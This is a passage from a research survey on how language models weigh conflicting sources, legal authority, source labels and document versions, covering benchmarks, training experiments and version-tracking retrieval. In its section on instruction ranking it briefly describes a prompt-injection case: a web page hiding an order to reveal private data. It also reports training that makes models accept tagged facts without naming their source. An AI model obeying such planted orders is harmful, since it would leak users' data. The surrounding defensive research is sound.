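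In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) ran a larger test with newer models and real court opinions. The test uses the CaseHOLD dataset, which relies on the fact that American judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets stating what the cited case held. Each item gives a passage with that note removed and five possible holdings. One is the holding the court wrote, and the other four are similarly worded holdings from different cases.

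Demir added a sixth option, that the passage cites the case for none of the listed holdings. He randomly chose 1,670 of the 5,314 items and replaced the correct holding in each with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. In one passage, a court declined to "introduce a remedy that in hindsight appears better" and cited a Ninth Circuit case. The substitute holding was about claims and remedies that a party raises too late. It had some of the right vocabulary, and all six ordinary language models in the study chose it.

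The study also included four decision models, a type that appeared in September 2026. They are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives percentages for all ten models, with the decision models first.

| Model | Picks a holding when none is right | Rejects all when one is right | Accuracy on original CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1 | 26.2 | 78.3 |
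| d1-ultra | 41.0 | 9.5 | 84.9 |
| pplx-decider | 56.5 | 1.8 | 88.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8 | 9.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8 | 4.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6 | 7.0 | 74.6 |
| Mistral Small | 65.1 | 7.7 | 70.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1 | 2.8 | 77.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6 | 2.1 | 67.4 |

Accuracy on the original task poorly predicted how often a model would pick a holding when none was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider both scored about 88% on the original task, but Gemini made this mistake 38% of the time and pplx-decider 57%. Most of the ordinary models were small and cheap, and Demir ran those that can reason at their lowest reasoning setting above none, so flagship models with more time to reason might do better.

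A low rate of wrong picks can also be misleading on its own. Qwen3-8B, which Demir tested separately, picked a wrong holding only 22% of the time, less often than any model in the table. But it also rejected all the options in 58% of the items that contained the right holding, so a lawyer would learn little from its refusals. After Demir fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to reproduce Jev's probabilities, it made both kinds of error about as often as Jev did.

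Demir got better results by combining models. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of a held-out set of items and needlessly rejected all the options in 3.0%. When he accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, and sent all other items to a person, wrong holdings fell to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Demir scores a system by

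cost = k × (wrong citations) + (unnecessary reviews),

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If k is 1, Gemini alone costs 21.4 and the pair 22.1, so the second model doesn't help. If k is 5, the costs are 95.0 and 59.7. No one has measured k for legal research, but a false citation that reaches a court is surely much worse than an extra look at a case.

The missing item in this experiment is the holding that a court attributed to a case. That case may not have bound the court that cited it, and another court may since have overruled it. Demir acknowledges that an authority can also be missing because it has been overruled or because the available case comes from the wrong jurisdiction, but he tests neither situation.

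The judge in Cleveland would pose a harder problem if a search found the Ninth Circuit decision and the treatise, which agree, but missed the Sixth Circuit decision. A model would have to warn her that a binding decision may exist elsewhere. A model that had only learned to reject irrelevant holdings would not give that warning.

### The same text under another name

Experiments on source labels come closest to testing whether the identity of a source matters to a model. Earlier work concentrated on the text itself. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models a disputed yes-or-no question with one paragraph supporting each side, and counted how often the answer agreed with each paragraph. Every pair appeared in both orders, because models tend to favour whichever paragraph is in a particular position. When models were asked directly which paragraphs were convincing,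 their judgements correlated little with their answers.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) held the text fixed and changed the source. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, building or event, such as the person's nationality. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media account or private individual. Using tables removed differences in writing style, and inventing the names removed the influence of any real organisation's reputation.

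Their measure is the change in a model's answer when the labels appear,

preference = P(A | labels) − P(A | no labels),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the fact in the first table. If a model is evenly split without labels and gives 60% to the first table once a government agency's name is above it and a private person's above the second, the preference is 10 percentage points.

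Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations over smaller ones, and social media accounts with more followers over those with fewer. Academic titles had only a weak effect.

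Repetition easily overturned this ranking. When the researchers showed a social media account's table twice, every model preferred it to the government agency's table, even though both copies came from the same account. The repetition shifted the models' preference by 30 percentage points on average. Naming two accounts above a single copy shifted it by only 6 points, so the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. This could be a serious problem in legal research, where many websites may quote a repealed clause and only one official page records its repeal. Telling the models that repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

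The models' preference for government agencies looks a little like respect for official rank, but it may only reflect an estimate of reliability. The invented agencies included civil registries, which are a sensible place to look up facts about a person. The experiment never required a model to follow a registry it judged to be wrong. The models tested also belong to families that newer ones have surpassed.

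### Fame and relevance

When an experiment uses real source names, the sources' reputations can affect a model's choices. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly small models by having them choose between news stories, research papers or products that had the same content but different sources. The larger models generally had stronger preferences between sources.

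Those preferences changed with the subject. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health, and 19% of the time if they were about computer vision. So at least some models don't simply rank sources by fame. But the journal suits health papers because of its expertise, while binding legal authority depends on jurisdiction. A Sixth Circuit decision, for example, binds a federal judge in Cleveland because her court is in that circuit.

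The models were less consistent about credentials. They generally preferred journals with a higher citation score, but the effect of a news outlet's age could depend on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the prompt used its name and 53% of the time when it used its handle on X. Such a model might also treat a court differently when a citation abbreviates the court's name.

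Khan and colleagues then used real news articles about 3,855 events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce their preference and sometimes strengthened it.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers paired results that met the same requirements, one from a website the model usually favoured and one from a website it usually avoided, then swapped the website labels. In academic search, models chose the same paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it had the favoured label. In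 shopping, the increase was 19 to 65 points.

These preferences could lead a model to select a worse result. In the ordinary searches, the researchers compared pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other and the model selected only one of them. The model typically selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favoured website and the better one came from an avoided website, but 2% of the time when the websites were the other way round. Other features of the worse result may have influenced the selection, since the researchers didn't swap the labels in these comparisons.

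Song and colleagues showed how such a preference can arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, labelled with the names of invented shops. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models learned to use the name as a shortcut for identifying the better product, and later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When the name appeared equally often on better and worse products, they chose it about half the time.

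Similarly, if the Supreme Court's position is usually the correct answer in a model's training examples, the model may come to favour any text with that court's name on it. This would work well in most federal cases but fail on a question of Ohio contract law, where the state's supreme court has final authority.

Models seem to rely on reputation most when they lack the information they need. When a shopper asked for a low price and neither listing gave a price, models sometimes said that a favoured shop was usually cheap. When the same price was added to both listings, the five models tested chose the favoured shop 3 to 28 percentage points less often. Similarly, if a user asks a legal question without naming a court, the model might assume the best-known one.

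These experiments show that models respond to the type of institution, its popularity and its relevance to the subject, even when writing style can't explain the choice. None of them tests binding rank, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment with courts. Researchers could ask a model which of two conflicting opinions a judge must follow, first in Cleveland and then in Seattle, and swap the Sixth and Ninth Circuit labels between the opinions to control for the quality of the reasoning. They could then add an opinion labelled as the Supreme Court's, which should prevail in both cities, to identify a model that had only learned to pair each city with its regional court.

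## Experiments in training models to weigh sources

A model can pick up a preference for a source from its training examples, as the experiment with invented shops showed. Researchers have also tried to create such preferences on purpose, using web addresses, credibility scores, lawyers' labels and dated questions. Most of this training teaches a model which sources tend to be right, and much less of it concerns which sources someone has to follow.

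### Web addresses in pretraining

Developers usually train a model on documents without any record of where they came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They did this for the first 90% of training and left the names out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten general tests, against 55.7% for the same model trained without the names. The model trained without names needed 240 billion tokens to catch up. They ran each experiment only once, but found gains at four model sizes and with three collections of text.

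The addresses also affected the finished model. On one test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Gao and colleagues also tried meaningless codes in place of the addresses, and concluded from the results that the tags mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. The model learns what text from each website is like, and a trivia website's text is like the answers to a quiz. The lower score with 4chan's address therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to distrust the site. A court's address would presumably help a model write like that court, but it would not show which judges have to follow the court's decisions.

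Allen-Zhu and Li tested a similar tag under tighter control in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They made seven-eighths of the training data junk, which sharply reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored. Adding a special symbol to the useful documents partly reversed that reduction. The model was never told what the symbol meant, so it must have learned during training to give the marked documents more weight. However, "useful" here meant only that the facts recurred often in training, so forty years of opinions applying *Chevron* would count as useful even though *Chevron* has been overruled.

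A developer could also label documents by quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared two kinds of label, a document's web address and a score from 0 to 5 for its educational value, and only the web address clearly sped up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a benefit from finer quality scores, so the earlier scores may have been too coarse. Both studies mainly examined how efficiently a model learns, and neither tested whether it would follow the better of two conflicting documents.

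Tags may also have a drawback. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags were worse than other models at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but did about as well with longer prompts. If the same holds for law, a model that had always seen the court's name in training might do poorly on a short question that names no court.

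### Tags for countries

The pretraining experiment closest to the problem of the forum tested whether models could match their answers to a country. The right answer to many questions, such as which agency publishes census figures, depends on the country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models from scratch on news articles. Some models saw each article's web address, country and continent, and others saw the same articles without this information. They then asked the models 1,700 questions that did not mention a country, each under two country labels with different right answers. A model passed if its preference between the answers moved in the right direction under both labels.

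| Model size | Country labels only in the test | Country labels in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with the labels helped by only two or three percentage points. Model size made a much bigger difference. The better 3-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards, still failed about three-quarters of the pairs.

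This test has the right form for law, because the question stays the same while the answer changes with the place. But which agency publishes a country's census is a plain fact that a model can learn from articles stating it, whereas few articles say which of two conflicting opinions a judge in Cleveland must follow. Mukherjee and colleagues also used the matched pairs only for testing, and trained the models on ordinary articles that happened to come from different countries.

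### Learning to trust a tag

A model can also learn how far to believe new statements from a source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with two tags made of random letters. A simplified version, with "qwerty" as the reliable tag and "zxcvbn" as the unreliable one, works like this:

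1. The model trains on definitions of made-up names and on questions about them. "Qwerty xyz Cleopatra" appears in one document, and another gives "queen" as the answer to what xyz did. "Zxcvbn abc Socrates" also appears, but the answers about abc are false for Socrates, such as that abc lived in the UK.
2. The model then trains on new definitions with no questions, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "zxcvbn qwe Curie". Nothing at this stage rewards the model for believing either one.
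3. The researchers ask about bgn and qwe.

The model was more likely to answer as if bgn were Darwin than as if qwe were Curie. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. Since the second stage treated both tags alike, the first stage must have changed how the model learned from later text. The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored them. When the tags were reliable 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag. That looks a little like a judge following a higher court even when it is wrong, except that the tag's influence depended on how often it was right, while a court of appeals binds the district courts below it even if it is often wrong.

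When the researchers asked directly who a made-up name stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This result has no good explanation. The model may have learned to distrust the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one, but that would not explain why it did worse with the reliable tag than with an unknown one. The result went away when the researchers combined the two stages.

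The experiment also suggests a problem with building trust into a model this way. The researchers examined the model's internal state as it answered questions about a made-up name. With the usual word order, they could not tell which tag had introduced the name. The model had absorbed the statement but showed no sign of retaining its source, which it would need to work out whom the statement binds.

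*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a way to teach a model which documents its knowledge came from. The researchers gave each training document an identifier, then fine-tuned the model to name the relevant document along with its answer. They tested it on documents that had appeared in pretraining but not in the fine-tuning examples. A separate program could use the identifier to look up whether a source is binding, since the identifier itself doesn't show this.

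Models may also keep some trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that its average internal states for the facts from each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training. This could help a model tell current information from outdated information if it was trained on documents in date order. If it was trained on a 2024 ruling before a 1998 opinion, the same signal would make the opinion appear newer.

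### Credibility scores

Without special training, models seem to make poor use of information about sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after a user reported a source's claim. Across the models, the size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Much of the problem was that the models misjudged how reliable the sources were. When the models were prompted to rate each source first, the size of the change had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the source's actual reliability.

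One remedy is to give the model a rating for each source. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan et al., 2024) attached credibility labels to the documents a model received and fine-tuned the model on answers that explained how to use the labels. The trained models handled irrelevant, outdated and false documents better. A designer could try the same method with labels such as "binding in this court" and "persuasive only". The model would then have to learn only what the labels mean, because someone else would already have determined each source's legal status, as in the experiments that gave models a document's end date.

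Another possibility is to train a model to produce the rating itself. *TRACE* (2025) describes a model with about a billion parameters that scores statements from 0.1 for completely unreliable to 1.0 for perfectly reliable. No source in the test set appeared in training, so the model had to judge the content instead of memorising which publishers were good. That makes sense for spotting misinformation, but it removes the information needed to identify binding sources, whose force comes from who issued them.

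### Training on when to follow a document

Preference training shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same question and adjusts it to favour the better one. KnowPO, a method from 2024, uses this to teach a model when to rely on a retrieved document. The worse answers either ignore a relevant document that contradicts the model's memory or rely on an irrelevant one. But a relevant document may not be authoritative. A superseded guideline on hepatitis is highly relevant to a question about hepatitis, so this training could make a model more likely to copy the old advice.

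*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) trained models to treat any fact inside a special tag as true. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. After training, models from three families believed 74% to 100% of the tagged facts from two public datasets not used in training, and they did so without mentioning the prompt. In a separate series of measurements, this share rose from about 16% after training on 100 facts to about 60% after 4,000.

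These models accept a statement because of where it appears, not because it is plausible, somewhat as a judge follows a binding source. But a judge can follow a precedent she thinks is wrong, and she cites it so that a higher court can see what she relied on. A model trained to take in a statement as fact, without mentioning its source, would not separate following the statement from accepting it as true, and would not show what it relied on.

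Training can also teach a model that a rule in its prompt does not apply. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a false rule with worked examples and then asked about the real world. In one case, a user has invented a law of mechanics in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time. The model is then asked for the actual net force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The invented law gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8. Among answers that matched either the true or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the true one 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%.

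The researchers then fine-tuned four small models on pairs of prompts that contained the same question. The examples in one prompt followed the true rule, while those in the other followed a false rule that the prompt described as private, hypothetical or not in use. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the true rule under this method, called J-ICL, and under two existing methods that train models to learn from examples in a prompt. It again leaves out answers that matched neither rule.

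| Model | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.7 | 22.9 | 26.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 | 24.3 | 9.8 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.1 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 4.3 | 20.3 | 43.3 |

Training a model simply to learn from examples made it more likely to apply a false rule, in some cases drastically. J-ICL helped three of the four models, but all of them still followed the false rule more often than the true one.

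The J in J-ICL stands for "jurisdiction", which Li and colleagues use to mean a rule's scope, not a court's territory. In each pair, the worked examples and the description of the rule both changed, but the right answer stayed the same. A model could therefore improve on these pairs by relying less on the examples and more on what it knew about the world. A judge often has to do the opposite and apply the rule in front of her even if she thinks it is mistaken.

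One check comes close to that situation. In the prompt, Li and colleagues stated that the false rule applied to the question, which made the rule's answer correct, and described it as either private or official. After J-ICL training, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer under both descriptions 96.8% of the time, so it had not simply learned to reject anything called private. But a model that ignored the descriptions would also give the same answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not establish "fully abstract or compositional authority reasoning".

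### Labels from legal scholars

For decades, political scientists and lawyers have built databases of court decisions by hand, recording details such as the issue, the parties and the outcome. In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) turned two of these databases into 260 classification tasks and fine-tuned small models on them. One database covers the Supreme Court since 1946, and the other the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. In each task, the model reads an opinion and answers a question about it, usually by choosing from a list. The 8-billion-parameter Lawma model got 87% right on opinions it had not seen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models tested in early 2025, got 78%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 40%.

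On seven of the ten tasks that the researchers studied closely, fine-tuning on only a few hundred examples was enough to match or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even a version of Lawma with 135 million parameters, far smaller than any commercial chatbot's model, came within about a point of Claude. Current models are much stronger, so the advantage of fine-tuning may have shrunk or disappeared.

One of the tasks asks whether the Supreme Court overruled any of its own precedents. Under the instructions, a precedent that the Court merely distinguished does not count. The tests on overruled cases measured the same skill. The 87% is an average over all the tasks, so it does not show how well Lawma does on this one. Another task is to identify the circuit, which human coders agreed on every time, but Lawma was right only 93% of the time. A tool that got the circuit wrong would often be wrong about where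 the decision binds.

The skills carried over only partly between courts. Training a Llama model on the appeals court tasks alone raised its accuracy on the Supreme Court tasks by as much as 18.8 percentage points, but the gain fell to 11.3 points as training went on. The model finished at about 52% on the Supreme Court tasks, compared with 82% for Lawma, which had trained on both sets of tasks. The two databases also ask different questions, so the change of court may not be the main reason for the gap.

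### Judges' own citation signals

American judges label many of their citations themselves. A judge who writes "see" before a case means that it supports her point, while "but see" marks a case that goes against it. Gupta, Rice and O’Connor (2025), in *𝛿-Stance*, used these signals to build a dataset of about 2.3 million citations without hiring anyone to label them. Each item contains the argument before the citation, the judge's short summary of the cited case, and a value based on the signal:

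| Signal | Value |
|---|---|
| "e.g." or no signal | +3 |
| "accord" | +2.5 |
| "see" | +2 |
| "see also" | +1.5 |
| "cf." | +1 |
| "see generally" | 0 |
| "but cf." | −1 |
| "but see" | −2 |
| "contra" | −3 |

A model has to predict the signal from the argument and the summary. The researchers fine-tuned models on 14,283 items, with equal numbers for each signal. On a simpler version with only four signals, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached an F1 score of 0.58, compared with 0.34 for the same model with only a prompt and 0.49 for GPT-4o. Guessing would have scored about 0.25. GPT-4o could usually tell whether a case supported or opposed an argument, but not how strongly. Extra pretraining on legal text made little difference after fine-tuning.

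The labels come from judges, but they don't record which cases the judges had to follow. In the researchers' own example, *State v. Lenarz*, Connecticut's highest court considered when a defendant must prove that the government's intrusion into his communications with his lawyer harmed him. It cited a federal court of appeals case with "see", which scores +2, and a US Supreme Court case with "cf.", which scores only +1, because the Supreme Court case concerned a slightly different point. Yet Connecticut's courts must follow the US Supreme Court on the federal Constitution, and they don't have to follow a federal court of appeals. The third case, cited with "but see", came from the state of Washington and did not bind them either.

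A case cited with a negative signal can still be binding. Gupta and colleagues mention *Solem v. Helm*, which judges often cite with negative signals. The Supreme Court has narrowed it but never overruled it, so it still binds. A model that treated the values as a measure of authority would rate it too low.

Judges take these signals from the *Bluebook*, a citation manual whose early editions often redefined them. The fine-tuned Mistral model did worse on citations from before about 1981, when the definitions largely settled. The manual changed the meaning of "see" in 1996 and restored the old one in its next edition. The model's accuracy on "see" barely changed in those years, which suggests that judges kept using the word as before, and that anyone relying on the edition then in force would have misread their citations.

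### Ranking instructions

Developers already train models to rank some kinds of text above others, but the ranking concerns instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2024, describes training a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a web page or other outside text. The training examples included conflicts, such as a web page containing a hidden order to reveal private data. The trained model became better at ignoring such orders, including in kinds of attack it had not seen in training.

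An instruction hierarchy determines which instructions a model should follow, but deciding what to tell the user also requires a ranking of sources. Suppose a judge asks a question and the search returns a Sixth Circuit opinion, a Ninth Circuit opinion and a treatise. None of them has authority over the model, so the instruction hierarchy puts all three at the bottom and doesn't help the model choose between them, even though the Sixth Circuit opinion may bind the judge. Legal texts are also full of commands. If an opinion orders district courts to apply a certain test, the model should report the order to the judge and not treat it as an instruction to itself.

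The companies' published rules for their models make the same distinction. The version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude released in January 2026 says the model should treat instructions found in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands. It also says the model should judge how reliable their content is, for example by trusting a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and by being sceptical of unreliable websites.

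The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default. A user or developer can grant them authority, for instance by telling the model to follow the steps in an attached file. This resembles a federal rule that makes a private standard binding by naming it, except that the authority granted is over the model's conduct. Neither document, in those versions, sets out how to decide which court's decision or which edition of a standard binds the person asking.

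### Training on dated legal questions

The training experiment that comes closest to teaching a model which sources are binding uses Chinese statutes. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 3,584 legal questions, of which 2,104 named a year. The model could search the web, read pages and look up 16 major statutes in a database that held every past version. It earned a reward only if its final answer was right. One task was to recite an article of a statute as it stood in a given year, using laws with 13 amended versions between 2000 and 2025.

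The right answer to such a question follows from the law in force at the time, even if a later version is better or better known. In one inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the model found that China's 2021 Civil Code had changed the rules on notarised wills. It then applied the older Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one. Systems that used the current code reached the opposite result.

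When reciting articles, the model scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct text. The next best system, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 63.3 without any search tools, so much of the gap must come from the database. On the other six tasks, the trained model averaged about 49%, roughly the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. A rival search system of the same size as the trained model, trained on the same questions, averaged about 37%.

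During training, the number of searches that included a date rose from about 100 to more than 250, although the researchers did not directly teach the model how to word its searches. The model had learned that the date mattered, but the database removed every version that was not in force on the relevant date. The results therefore don't show whether the model could have chosen the right version if it had received several.

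### Pairs that differ only in forum or date

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on pairs in which every source stays the same and only the forum or date changes. Fan and colleagues may have asked about the same article in two different years, but their database would have returned a different text for each year. J-ICL pairs keep the question and change the examples. *PROSE* (2026), which aims to correct a bias towards guilty verdicts, changes one fact so that a guilty defendant becomes innocent. It holds the legal doctrine fixed, which is the reverse of what is needed here.

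Several tests vary the authority, the place or the date. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) keeps the facts of a human rights case but changes which article of the European Convention the model must apply, for example from the right to private life to the ban on torture. *CrossLex* (2026) matches 55 legal issues across jurisdictions, including China and California, and includes wrong answers that would be right in another jurisdiction. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) pairs each fact with a date when it was true and a date when it was not. Researchers could adapt any of these designs for training.

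Such training would remove the shortcuts that ordinary examples leave open. Suppose the binding decision is also the newer one in 80% of a model's training examples. The model can get 80% of them right by always choosing the newer decision, without learning anything about courts. Now put the same two opinions, x, before a judge in Cleveland and a judge in Seattle, who must follow different ones. A model that looks only at the opinions gives a single answer, h(x), to both judges, so

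accuracy = ½ (1 + 0) = 50%.

The same limit applies to any shortcut based on the opinions' age, length, style, fame or quality of reasoning. To do better, the model has to use the forum. Similarly, pairs that differ only in date would require the model to use the date to judge whether a source has been superseded.

The training set would also need pairs in which the answer stays the same, or a model could learn that a new city or year always means a new answer. For example, moving a case from Cleveland to Detroit doesn't change which federal precedents are binding, because both cities are in the Sixth Circuit, and moving a *Chevron* question from 2020 to 2022 doesn't change the answer either. In some pairs, the binding opinion should also be clearly less well reasoned than the persuasive one, so that a model that prefers good reasoning to binding force would answer incorrectly.

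A model could still pass by memorising which cities belong to which circuit, so the final test should use an invented court system. Researchers would also need to run that test before the extra training, since a strong model of late 2026 may already pass it.

Forum pairs should be fairly easy to make. Statute sets the boundaries of the federal circuits, so when two courts of appeals have published conflicting readings of the same law, a researcher can make a pair by changing only the city in the question. Date pairs would take more work, because someone has to establish when each source lost its force.

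## Comparisons of retrieval systems that track versions

A retrieval system that records when each version of a rule applied can give the model only the version that governs the question, so the model doesn't have to work out which one applies. In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared such systems with ordinary search, mostly on tests they had built themselves.

### Why ordinary search mixes versions

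Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Suppose a shop's old rule reads "Customers may return unopened goods for a full refund within 30 days" and the new one is the same except for the number. A customer asks, "How many days do customers have to return goods?" In the simplest form of cosine similarity, each text becomes a list of word counts. The question has 9 words and each version of the rule has 12. Four words of the question ("days", "customers", "return" and "goods") appear in both versions, so both score

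4 / (√9 × √12) ≈ 0.38.

The versions get the same score because they differ only in the number, which the question leaves out. An embedding model would probably score them slightly differently, but the difference would not depend on which rule is in force.

Naming the version in the question may not help a system retrieve the right page. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, asked an ordinary system for the default value of a setting in PyTorch 2.0. PyTorch added that setting in version 2.1, so the right answer is that 2.0 doesn't have it. The system ranked the 2.0 page last of the seven versions, because the later pages discuss the setting and so look more relevant.

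In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) tested on 98 pairs of sentences whether similarity can show that a new sentence contradicts a stored one. Contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original, and restatements 0.80. Changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does, so no cut-off could reliably separate an update from a repetition.

### Searching within one version

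VersionRAG avoids the problem by labelling every passage in advance. It prepares a collection in four main steps:

1. Read each document's title and version from its file name or text.
2. Group the versions of the same document and put them in order.
3. Cut each version into passages and label each passage with its document and version.
4. Record what changed between neighbouring versions, using the publisher's list of changes or a comparison of the two texts.

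A language model identifies which document and version a question concerns, and whether the question is about the content, the list of versions or a change. For questions about content, the system searches only the passages with the matching label.

The record of changes is for questions such as "When did Python add this option?" The manual for version 3.13 may describe the option while the manual for 3.12 doesn't, but ordinary search can't find a statement that 3.13 introduced it if neither manual contains one.

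An early version of the paper reported 90% accuracy, compared with 58% for plain retrieval, and Xu cites these figures. The current version has larger tests, with 869 questions on software documentation and 547 on five amended UK Acts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with two of the four language models tested.

| System | Software, GPT-5.4 mini | Software, Qwen3-32B | UK Acts, GPT-5.4 mini | UK Acts, Qwen3-32B |
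|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 40.5 | 57.6 | 24.5 | 26.0 |
| TG-RAG, a graph organised by date | 52.1 | 34.0 | 32.2 | 18.3 |
| VersionRAG without its record of changes | 87.4 | 78.8 | 70.4 | 64.5 |
| VersionRAG | 94.4 | 84.2 | 74.8 | 72.0 |

Most of the gain came from labelling passages by document and version. Stuhlmann and colleagues also tested a system with no graph, which only filtered passages by these labels. With GPT-5.4 mini, it answered 85.5% of the software questions correctly, almost the same as VersionRAG without its record of changes, which scored 86.1% on the same index. The record of changes helped mainly with changes not stated in any document, where it raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 59% to 86%. An organisation that only needs the wording of a rule in a given version could therefore get most of the benefit from a filter, which many search programs already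 offer.

The system also performed fairly well when versions were missing from the archive. With only about a quarter of the versions available, it identified the exact version that introduced a change 20% of the time. But 85% of the time it identified the right interval between the remaining versions, the most precise answer those documents could support.

VersionRAG assumes that each document has a single sequence of versions, which is often not true in law. A section of a UK Act can have one wording in England and another in Scotland on the same day. Stuhlmann and colleagues acknowledge that they model only one way a document can vary, and that no lawyers reviewed their legal questions.

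### Graphs of legal norms

Legal information specialists have developed a more detailed structure, in which an article of a statute and its successive wordings are separate entries. Suppose Article 12 gives taxpayers 30 days to appeal from 1 January 2010 and 60 days from 1 July 2024. The graph has one entry for Article 12, one for each wording, and one for the act that made the change. To find what the article said on a given date, a program chooses the wording for which

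start ≤ date < end.

For 15 March 2023, this gives the 30-day wording. The program compares dates and doesn't need a language model or a similarity score for this step. Articles that an amendment doesn't change keep their existing entries, so changing one article out of a hundred adds only one new wording. If a court later strikes down the amending act, the program can also find every wording the act introduced.

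Hudson de Martim proposed a retrieval system that tracks versions in 2025 and illustrated it with the Brazilian Constitution. VersionRAG's test on UK Acts gives some idea of how much tracking versions can help, because the versions in the test are the texts of the Acts at particular dates.

Retrieving a law's wording on a given date may not settle which rule applies, because an old wording can still govern later disputes about earlier events. Legislatures also pass retroactive laws. If a parliament changes a tax rule in June 2025 with effect from January, the new rule governs income from March, but a taxpayer in March could have known only the old one. Database designers have long handled this by storing two dates for each fact: when it is true and when someone recorded it. A graph that stores only the first date can't show what the taxpayer could have known in March.

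### Ledgers that retire old facts

Many documents have no version numbers at all. MemStrata, Yadav's system, keeps a ledger of facts and updates it by a fixed rule:

1. Turn each new statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "session timeout", "is set to" and "1800 seconds".
2. Look for an active entry with the same subject and relation.
3. If there is none, store the new fact. If there is one with the same value, treat the statement as a repetition.
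4. If the value differs, close the old entry, link it to the new one and make the new one active.
5. Search only active entries when a question arrives.

The old entry stays in the ledger with an end date, so a later version of the system could answer questions about the past, though Yadav did not test this.

A test of MemStrata used 90 pairs of statements about software, such as two settings for the same timeout. For each pair, the model was asked for the current value. When it had to answer, it gave the old value 29 times with plain retrieval and once with MemStrata. The error rate with plain retrieval ranged from 15% to 40%, depending on the kind of fact.

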